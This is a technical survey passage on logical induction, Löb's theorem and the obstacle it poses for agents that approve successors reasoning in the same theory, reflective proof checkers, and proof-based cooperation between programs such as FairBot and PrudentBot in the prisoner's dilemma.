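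So far P has been an extra symbol with no definition. Christiano also asked for a formula of arithmetic that defines a distribution accurate about that formula. But T might prove something about the defined distribution that rules out the required fixed point. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat prevent this with a formula describing a procedure that first searches for a proof in T that its own output will not have certain values. If it finds such a proof, it outputs exactly those values. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure goes on to compute a fixed point using a halting oracle. The resulting distribution is limit computable and accurate about its own definition, but T cannot rule out any finite list of values for it. Benson-Tilsen regards this as a weakness for agents that need to reason about their own beliefs. A commenter replied that such an agent could observe its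 own probabilities and update on them.

### Beliefs as market prices

Coherence is also an unreasonable standard for a reasoner that needs time to calculate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a coherent distribution must give it the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2, with no time allowed for the calculation. Mercier and colleagues also object to limit computable distributions, because at no finite stage do we know how close an approximation is. They end by asking for a computable assignment of probabilities that learns logical facts, perhaps by considering "impossible worlds" that are not fully consistent. Logical induction, which they do not mention, does roughly this.

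A logical inductor is a program that sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences on each day n = 1, 2, 3, …. The price of a sentence is the program's probability for it, and a share in the sentence is worth 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of T over the same days. A trader is a program that places an order each day to buy or sell shares. It must write its order in time polynomial in n, and the order must depend continuously on the prices.

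Many sentences will never be proved or disproved, so traders' shares in them must be valued some other way. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, prices would estimate provability, and shares in an undecidable sentence and in its negation would both be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", an assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems a theorem prover has listed so far. A plausible world may still be inconsistent in ways the prover has not yet revealed.

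A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. For instance, if the prices of φ and its negation kept adding up to 0.9, a trader could buy one share of each every day for a sure profit of 0.1, so the criterion rules out this pattern continuing forever.

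Among other things, the criterion implies that if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n. It also learns about its own probabilities in a way that resembles the reflection scheme. If today's probability for φ is between a and b, with a small margin to spare, then the inductor gives "today's probability for φ is between a and b" a probability close to 1. The margin and the gap between that probability and 1 both shrink to zero over time.

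This self-knowledge is possible because the traders' orders are continuous. For each day n, let Hₙ be the sentence "the price of Hₙ on day n is below 1/2". A trader who bought a share whenever the price was below 1/2 and sold one otherwise would gain at least 1/2 every day, whatever the price. But a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price can switch from buying to selling only by ordering nothing at some price in between, and the market can choose that price. The price of Hₙ on day n converges to 1/2 as n grows.

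### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor in two steps. The first is a market maker that defeats a single trader whose order it can calculate for any prices. If p is the current price of a sentence and q is the number of shares the trader would buy (negative for a sale), the market maker replaces p with

min(1, max(0, p + q)).

At a fixed point of this rule, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot profit in any world. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* lists logical inductors among the things that can be proved to exist using fixed-point theorems like Brouwer's.

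An approximate fixed point is enough, however. Suppose the rule changes every price by less than δ. If the trader buys q shares at price p, then either q is below δ or p is above 1 − δ. The profit on that sentence is at most q(1 − p), which is less than δ times the larger of 1 and q. The same bound holds for sales. The market maker can therefore keep the whole day's profit below 2⁻ⁿ by making δ small. Sperner's lemma guarantees that suitable fractional prices exist, so a program can test sets of fractional prices one by one until it finds one that works. RCA₀ proves that this search ends.

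The second step combines all efficient traders into one firm. A program can list the traders, and on day n the firm includes the first n of them. It gives each trader k a separate account for every whole-number budget b, scales down the orders in that account so that the account can never lose more than b, and then multiplies them by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The firm's total losses are therefore at most 2, the sum of b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all accounts. The market maker sets each day's prices so that the firm's total gains stay below 1. If some trader exploited the market, its losses would stay within some budget b, and the account with that budget would eventually gain more than 3 even after scaling. The other accounts together can lose at most 2, so the firm would gain more than 1, which is impossible.

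### What the market gives up

The prices on any given day may be incoherent, but they converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices are coherent. No program can compute these limits, because no coherent distribution over arithmetic is computable. The limits are also more uncomputable than a reflective distribution has to be. The limiting price of a sentence is 1 if T proves it and below 1 if not. To learn whether a program stops, we can search for a proof in Peano arithmetic that it does and, at the same time, read digits of the limiting price of "this program stops". Eventually we either find a proof or see that the price is below 1, which means the program never stops. The limiting prices therefore compute the halting set, whereas some coherent reflective distributions are low and so cannot compute it.

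This also rules out any general guarantee about how fast prices converge. If a program could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within a given distance of its limit, another program could compute the limits. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own convergence bounds poor.

The running time is worse still. Each day, the market maker has to find prices for every sentence the firm trades. With 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ combinations, and testing each one means checking the firm's profit under the possible truth assignments. The algorithm also can't decide which questions are worth computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

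## Agents that must trust the proofs of their successors

So far, strong axioms have appeared only in mathematicians' proofs about an agent. An agent that acts on proofs also has axioms of its own, and these limit what it can conclude about other agents that reason the same way. The limits matter most when an agent designs its successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this task to ordinary planning, in which we settle part of the plan and rely on our future selves to work out the rest. An agent that could predict all its successor's decisions would have little reason to build it.

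### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. We can number T's proofs, so a formula of arithmetic can express "T proves A", which we write as □A. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if T is consistent, it does not prove "not □(0 = 1)", the formula that expresses T's consistency. Martin Löb's theorem (1955) states that, for any sentence A, T proves □A → A, which expresses that a proof of A in T would be reliable, only if T also proves A.

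The standard proofs use sentences that refer to themselves and three facts about □:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

These facts hold for the usual provability formula, but they can fail for other formulas that pick out the same theorems. Suppose we read □A as "T has a proof of A and no earlier proof of its negation". If T is consistent, this formula holds for exactly the theorems of T. But T can now prove "not □(0 = 1)", by taking its proof that 0 ≠ 1 and checking that none of the finitely many earlier proofs proves 0 = 1.

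To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that T proves □A → A, and construct a sentence C that T proves equivalent to "□C → A".

1. T proves C → (□C → A), by the choice of C.
2. T also proves that it proves this, and therefore proves □C → (□□C → □A).
3. T proves □C → □□C, so it proves □C → □A.
4. Since T proves □A → A, it proves □C → A.
5. This is equivalent to C, so T proves C, and therefore □C.
6. From □C and □C → A, T proves A.

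Gödel's theorem is the case where A is "0 = 1", because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses the consistency of T.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only simple rules for implication, so it is constructive and turns any proof of □A → A into a proof of A. It also works for very weak theories, such as elementary arithmetic, which has exponentiation but only a restricted form of induction. RCA₀, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC all contain elementary arithmetic, so an agent cannot avoid Löb's theorem by reasoning in a stronger theory.

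The same problem affects standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that these logics use the three facts about □ as rules for what an agent knows or believes. They usually add that the agent's knowledge is true or that its beliefs are consistent. If the language also allows self-referential sentences about the agent's beliefs, Löb's argument produces a contradiction, so the paper proposes weaker logics.

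### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. Their *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* studies agents that approve successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that those successors can approve similar successors in turn.

Suppose an agent has a goal G, such as never overwriting a certain file, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is compatible with G. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. For each action open to the successor, let b be the statement that the successor takes it. The agent knows that the successor will take the action only if T proves b → G. To conclude that G will hold, it needs

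□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only when it already proves b → G. The agent can therefore approve the successor only if it can show in advance that every action the successor might take is safe. In that case it doesn't need to rely on the successor's proofs.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates this with a machine that is permitted to act once it proves A. An assistant that reasons in the same theory reports a proof of A. From this the machine can conclude □A, that A is provable, but not A itself, so it must check the whole proof line by line even though it already knows the check will succeed. If the machine has a short proof that A is provable, but every proof of A is astronomically long, it may never be able to act.

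We could let the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A. This fixes both cases, but the machine can still prove "A or □A" without proving either part. It can also prove that T proves A(n) for every n, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind avoids the second problem. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that every A(n) is provable, because either n is not the number of such a proof, and a finite check confirms this, or it is, and then T proves everything. If T also proved that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

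Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a conclusive justification. The new system can infer from A that A is assertible, but has no axiom for inferring A from its assertibility. It also gives up excluded middle for sentences that contain the predicate, since otherwise "this sentence is not assertible" would make a contradiction assertible. The system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. If the original axioms of arithmetic are true, it never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible. A machine could therefore rely on its assistant if the machine's designers let it act on assertible sentences. But the designers must trust the original axioms, because the machine cannot prove that those axioms are true.

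A theory can sometimes assert its own truth if it does not identify its own program. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that a theory that asserts its own truth and identifies its own program, along with some other mild axioms, must contain a falsehood. The paper also constructs true theories that narrowly avoid this combination. This is of limited use to an agent that writes near-copies of itself, since such an agent can hardly avoid knowing its own program.

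### Ever weaker successors

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is PA and each Tₖ₊₁ adds to Tₖ the axioms "if Tₖ proves A, then A" for all sentences A. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. After ten replacements, the agent uses PA and cannot approve a successor that also uses PA.

Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied ways to continue such sequences past the finite stages. The next theory, T_ω, contains the axioms of every Tₖ. An agent that starts with T_ω can give its first successor any Tₖ, but this choice limits how many generations can follow. Starting at a later stage allows more choices of this kind. But the stages are numbered by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agents always run out of theories. Each successor can also prove less than its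 predecessor.

### Chains with no last theory

There are also infinite sequences S₀, S₁, S₂, … in which every theory proves the consistency of the next. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list one. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports the answer, due to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. A program can list such a sequence, even one whose theories are all true, but PA cannot prove that each theory proves the consistency of the next.

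Löb's theorem explains why. Suppose PA could prove that every Sₙ extends PA and proves the consistency of Sₙ₊₁. Let D be the statement that all these theories are inconsistent. If PA proved D, every Sₙ would prove that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Sₙ also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Sₙ would be inconsistent and D would be true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D. Since PA proves D, the same argument shows that every Sₙ is inconsistent.

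Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence, developed with Paul Christiano, that avoids this problem. Each Sₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

If n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, PA can check for any particular n that n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Sₙ proves the consistency of Sₙ₊₁. PA can't prove this for all n at once, because that would prove the consistency of ZFC. Each theory refers to the next without end, which makes the definition look circular, but Stiennon explains in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence of theories fits a similar definition.

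If ZFC is consistent, so is S₀. The argument starts within ZFC by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent and taking n to be the smallest number that codes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. The extra axiom of Sₙ then has no effect, so Sₙ is equivalent to PA, Sₙ₋₁ to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on up to S₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If S₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by a finite calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Since the consistency of each Sₙ implies that of Sₙ₊₁, all the extra axioms are true.

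Fallenstein also gives a version of the sequence that does not need ZFC, in which the condition refers to proofs of 0 = 1 in S₀ itself. We then only have to believe that PA remains consistent however many times we add the statement that the theory so far is consistent.

This approach restricts agents to goals that something never happens, such as "the file is never overwritten", and excludes goals such as "the job eventually finishes". If Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent reasoning in Sₙ can trust a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that something never happens. If it did happen, a finite calculation would show it, and Sₙ₊₁ could prove that too, contradicting its own earlier proof.

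Stronger forms of consistency allow agents to have more goals. A theory is 1-consistent if every program it proves will stop actually stops. Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list 1-consistent theories that each prove the 1-consistency of the next. An agent that uses such theories can also have the goal that every request eventually gets an answer.

The next level is 2-consistency, and there such sequences no longer exist. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every m there is an n that passes this check". Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no program can list 2-consistent theories that each prove the 2-consistency of the next. Let E be the statement that some program lists such a sequence. Suppose E is true, and let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be the sequence. The claim that each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next has the form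 above, because it means that for every theory in the sequence there is a suitable proof. S₀ is therefore consistent with this claim. S₀ also proves that S₁ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with the existence of a suitable sequence starting at S₁, and hence with E. A weak theory of arithmetic with E added can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this combined theory is inconsistent, so E is false.

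*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) raises the question of whether a limit computable sequence could succeed where a computable one fails. Łełyk and Walsh show that it cannot if the sequence supplies a program that lists the axioms of each theory, provided that each theory proves that the sequence contains a next one. It can if the sequence only determines which sentences are axioms of which theory. The negative result is the relevant one for agents, because an agent has to write its successor as a program.

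Chains can be longer if the theories in them are allowed to be false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves "if the next theory proves A, then A" for all sentences A, but Fallenstein points out that these theories are unsound. Łełyk and Walsh describe a similar sequence due to Albert Visser, with a condition about contradictions in ZF. Every theory in it proves that ZF is inconsistent. Adding the consistency of ZF to these theories would let them prove that all the conditions hold at once, and a version of the Löbian argument would then show that they are inconsistent. An agent that uses such a theory may wrongly prove that some program stops, so it could approve a successor that puts off a job forever.

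Agents that reason about all sets of natural numbers face a stricter limit. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) consider extensions of ACA₀ that are sound for statements of the form "every set of natural numbers has this arithmetical property". They show that there is no infinite sequence of such theories, computable or not, in which each theory proves the next sound in this sense. Each theory has an ordinal rank, which is higher than the rank of any such theory it proves sound.

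### Reflection in a proof checker

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a version of this trust in software. HOL, or higher-order logic, is a formal logic for reasoning about functions and sets, and HOL4 is a program that checks proofs in it. The paper defines a copy of HOL inside HOL4 and proves statements of the form "if the copy proves A, then A".

Their work relies on a machine-checked soundness theorem from *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues. The theorem implies that anything HOL proves is true in all models of its axioms. For a given statement A, the software constructs a model that matches the world outside the copy and proves that A is true in the model exactly when A is true outside. So if the copy proves A, then A is true in the model and therefore true outside the copy.

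Fallenstein and Kumar guarantee such a model by assuming that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than HOL's basic infinite type. This is an uncountable size that we cannot reach from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. ZFC cannot prove that one exists, if ZFC is consistent, because the sets below it form a model of ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar say that the assumption is stronger than necessary. The soundness theorem needs only a universe of sets with pairs, unions, power sets, subsets picked out by any property, and an infinite set, and ZFC proves that such universes exist. HOL4 checked the proof that an inaccessible cardinal supplies one.

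If proofs inside the copy assume n nested inaccessibles, the outer proof must assume n + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar use a technique called model polymorphism to keep a self-replacing system from running out of inaccessibles. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v and any updated versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the current system requires a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessibles implies Safe(t, v). The reflection principle then gives Safe(t, v) from t + 1 nested inaccessibles, so the current system is safe for t + 1 updates. Each update uses up one inaccessible but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so each version can require the same kind of proof from the next.

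To cover every t, the outer theory needs a cardinal at the top of nested chains of every finite length. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, is enough. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessibles below it would also be enough. Nested universes of the weaker kind would probably work too, and ZFC proves that they exist. Gödel's theorem requires the outer assumption to be stronger than the inner one, but not to involve large cardinals.

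HOL4 checked the reflection principles, including the one for model polymorphism, but Fallenstein and Kumar left building a working self-modifying system for later. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) names toy models of agents as the next goal. It also reports that the main unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement apply to many types of object.

A system can avoid these assumptions if its updates never increase what it can prove. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that can switch to a faster proof checker but must first prove that the new one accepts only statements the old one could prove. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes more generally that self-modifications should carry proofs. If the proof checker and its logic stay fixed, designers can verify them once from outside. But the obstacle returns if an update may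 introduce a new checker that the old one has to approve.

### Theories without multiplication

Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Each has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Willard's theories avoid this inconsistency because they do not prove that multiplication is total, that is, that every two numbers have a product. They use operations such as subtraction and division instead. Such a theory can prove that 12 divided by 4 is 3, but not that every number has a square.

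Multiplication matters because repeated squaring produces very long numbers quickly, as in three-player games, while each doubling adds only one binary digit. Gödel's argument requires a theory to prove that the numbers representing certain long proofs exist. Without multiplication, the theory cannot prove that all these numbers exist, so at least one of the three facts about □ fails.

If one of Willard's theories proves that every two numbers have a sum, its statement of its own consistency covers only proofs in a restricted format that does not allow the usual use of lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard gives up the axiom that every number has a successor, in addition to multiplication. Some of these theories can still prove versions of all of PA's theorems stating that every number passes a particular check.

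Even if an agent's theory proves its own consistency, the agent may be unable to trust a successor. It also has to get from consistency to the conclusion that when the theory proves something never happens, it never does. PA allows this inference because it can show that any counterexample would yield a formal proof that the statement is false, which would make the theory inconsistent. A theory that cannot show that long proofs exist may not allow the same inference.

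### Trust without proof

One objection is that real agents would use evidence and probabilities to choose successors, as people do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent could be 99.9% sure that T is sound, without proving it, and build a successor that relies on T.

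Defenders of proof-based agents reply that small risks add up when a system modifies itself many times. If each of a billion modifications has a one in a million chance of going wrong, we should expect about a thousand failures. Keeping the expected number of failures below 0.01 would require a risk per modification below one in a hundred billion, which ordinary testing can rarely establish. This is a good argument for proving that individual modifications are safe, but a weaker one for requiring a proof that T is sound, because all the modifications share the same risk that T is unsound, and that risk does not grow with their number.

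Probabilistic agents still need a reason to trust their successors' probabilities. The coherent, reflective distributions of the previous section assign probability 0 to their own coherence and reflection, so using probabilities does not guarantee self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors do have a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its future probability for a sentence being above p, a logical inductor's current probability for that sentence is at least about p.

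This result concerns beliefs, but an agent must also choose actions. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent would approve successors like itself. They sketch such results for several kinds of agent that maximize expected utility. *Embedded Agency* observes that earlier results covered only limited decision procedures, such as looking for any outcome above a fixed threshold.

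*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers reasoners that revise numerical estimates in response to arguments weaker than proofs. Such a reasoner might change an estimate after learning that a good argument exists, without seeing it. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but nobody had a model of such a reasoner precise enough to test the idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. If the risk of approving a bad successor is at most ε in each generation, the risk over n generations is at most nε. This bound becomes useless after 1/ε generations, unless later successors meet increasingly strict standards.

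## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, but it also allows programs to cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In his example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and if either player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect.

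This equilibrium is fragile because one extra comment in the code ends the cooperation. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their FairBot, unlike Garrabrant's agent of the same name, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

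The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both proof searches seem bound to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, none of whom at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

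Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Here □A means that PA proves A. From the two programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would give proofs of both parts, so PA also proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev discovered this argument. It does not require the two programs to have the same code, so they may even be written in different programming languages.

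Two FairBots do not both defect, because that would require both searches to fail, and the proof exists. The outcome depends on which move a proof triggers. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. By the same argument, two CUPODs prove that they will defect, and do, even though CUPOD looks more trusting than FairBot.

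### PrudentBot and provability logic

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would score more by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this with a second check. It cooperates if both PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

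PrudentBot cannot distinguish CooperateBot from FairBot by what PA proves about their moves against it, because PA proves that both cooperate. It therefore must use a check that involves a third program.

Barasz and colleagues define "modal agents", which choose their moves by a formula built from □, "and", "or" and "not". Every reference to the opponent's moves must be inside a □. Provability logic, the system of rules that □ obeys, has its own fixed-point theorem. When two modal agents' formulas refer to each other, the theorem gives an explicit formula for each move, and PA proves that this solution is unique.

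A program can therefore calculate the moves without searching for proofs. It uses a chain of imaginary worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □A holds in a world if A holds in every lower-numbered world. Each agent's move in a world depends only on lower-numbered worlds, so we can fill in the moves in order, starting from world 0. The moves eventually stop changing, and the final moves are the ones the agents actually make. PA proves a statement about the moves if it holds in every world, and PA+1 proves it if it holds in every world except possibly world 0. In the table, C means "cooperate" and D means "defect".

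| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| The same, if PrudentBot uses PA for both checks | C | D | D | D |

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement counts as provable there, as if PA were inconsistent. FairBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot in world 0. PA cannot rule out this world, so it does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 does. PrudentBot needs PA+1 because, if it used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

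No modal agent is best against all others. For any two modal agents that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### What the idealized version needs

FairBot as defined is uncomputable, because its move depends on whether a proof of any length exists. Suppose its opponent runs some program Q and cooperates if Q stops. PA can prove that Q stops whenever it does, and there is no such proof if Q runs forever, so FairBot cooperates exactly when Q stops. FairBot's moves therefore solve the halting problem, and an oracle for the halting set is enough to compute them. A reflective oracle needs less power than this, since some reflective oracles are low.

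The cooperation depends only on weak axioms. Löb's theorem holds in elementary arithmetic, and the fixed points are explicit formulas, so the argument doesn't require compactness or weak König's lemma. Selecting a solution is also easy, because one procedure finds the unique solution for any pair of modal agents.

Some outcomes depend on consistency. As the table shows, FairBot defects against DefectBot if and only if PA is consistent, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent. ZFC proves both outcomes, but PA proves neither. Mutual cooperation between two FairBots does not depend on consistency, because if PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed and they would still cooperate.

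### Programs that stop

Critch replaces FairBot with FairBot_k, which tries every string of up to k characters as a possible proof and then stops. The result about two FairBots still holds for large k, by a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof lengths.

The theorem assumes that the proof system can express every computable function, abbreviate long expressions, and write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. It also requires a function E such that, if a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists.

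Write □ₙA for "A has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c·lg k) for every constant c. If the system proves

□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, p(k) says that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k.

The proof fits within the limit because Löb's argument has a fixed length and covers all k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters. Even a proof about the resulting proof takes about E(c·lg k) characters, which is less than k for large k.

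Critch expected E to be linear in a well-designed system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker bound for a specific extension of PA, with E a polynomial of degree 16. They checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. The weaker bound is enough because E applies only to numbers about the size of lg k. But (lg k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³², so the bound does not cover search limits of any practical size.

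In some of their proofs, Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. Over RCA₀, this theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma. They use it only to show that a finite proof exists, which a program can then find by listing all proofs.

They also settled what happens when FairBot_k meets a CUPOD with the same limit. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into CUPOD, and turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

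### How the search limit grows

A proof about a program has to mention the program, so a longer opponent calls for a longer search. Critch considers agents that search up to k + G(ℓ) characters when the opponent's code has ℓ characters. Two such agents cooperate, for all large enough values of their own k, if

G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ),

where f grows faster than E(c·lg k) for every constant c but more slowly than k.

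If E is linear, we can take f(k) = (lg k)². Then f(2^ℓ) is ℓ², and the agents need more than 6ℓ² extra characters, which is 6 million for an opponent of 1,000 characters and 600 million for one of 10,000. If we only know that E has degree 16, we can take f(k) = (lg k)¹⁷, and the agents need more than 6 × 10⁵¹ extra characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters.

These are lengths of proofs, and searching for the proofs takes far longer. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Practical theorem provers use better methods than trying every string, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for these provers too.

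A different agent design makes the proofs shorter. Suppose each member of a group cooperates if it can prove "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". If x stands for "everyone cooperates", then □(□x → x) → x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains a lemma by James Payor that derives x from this assumption. Since x implies □x → x, a proof of x would give a proof of □x → x, and x would then follow by the assumption. So □x → x is a theorem. Because it is a theorem, □(□x → x) holds, and the assumption gives x. This argument needs no self-referential sentence beyond the agents themselves. It also doesn't use the fact that □A implies □□A, which is the main obstacle in the bounded form of Löb's theorem because of the proof length it requires. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this approach is about three times as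 efficient in proof length.

### PrudentBot with a limit

Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. The choice of parameters matters for PrudentBot. To cooperate with its copy, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which is true only because one of the copy's proof searches fails. The idealized PrudentBot uses the extra axiom of PA+1 to prove that this search fails. A bounded PrudentBot, whose searches are limited to proofs of k characters, needs a proof that no PA proof of about k characters or fewer ends in a contradiction.

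PA can prove this for any particular k by checking every string. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least k^ε characters for some ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about k characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues show that if PrudentBot uses the same limit for both checks, its move against its copy depends on this kind of problem. The two cooperate if the proof they need fits within k characters, and defect otherwise.

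A much larger limit K for the check against DefectBot should avoid the problem. Let K be exponential in k, so that K characters are enough to write out every step of a failed search through all proofs of up to k characters. PA can then prove, in about lg k characters, that the second check will succeed. This is because either the copy's search fails, which can be proved in at most K characters, or PA has a proof of a contradiction about k characters long, in which case every short statement has a proof within the limit. The rest of the argument is the same as for FairBot. But trying every string of up to K characters takes time doubly exponential in k.

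### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to simulate opponents without an infinite regress. The "ε-grounded FairBot" cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. This approach requires neither proof search nor Löb's theorem.

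The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, which a defector can exploit, so ε cannot be too large. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. A program that always defects against the ε-grounded FairBot gets 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average, which is no more than it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 2/3.

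The method resembles tit-for-tat, with simulations in place of earlier rounds, and Oesterheld extends it to other strategies for repeated games. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the ε-grounded simulating program also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. PA proves that the simulating program cooperates if FairBot does, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the simulating program, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. It must accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability.

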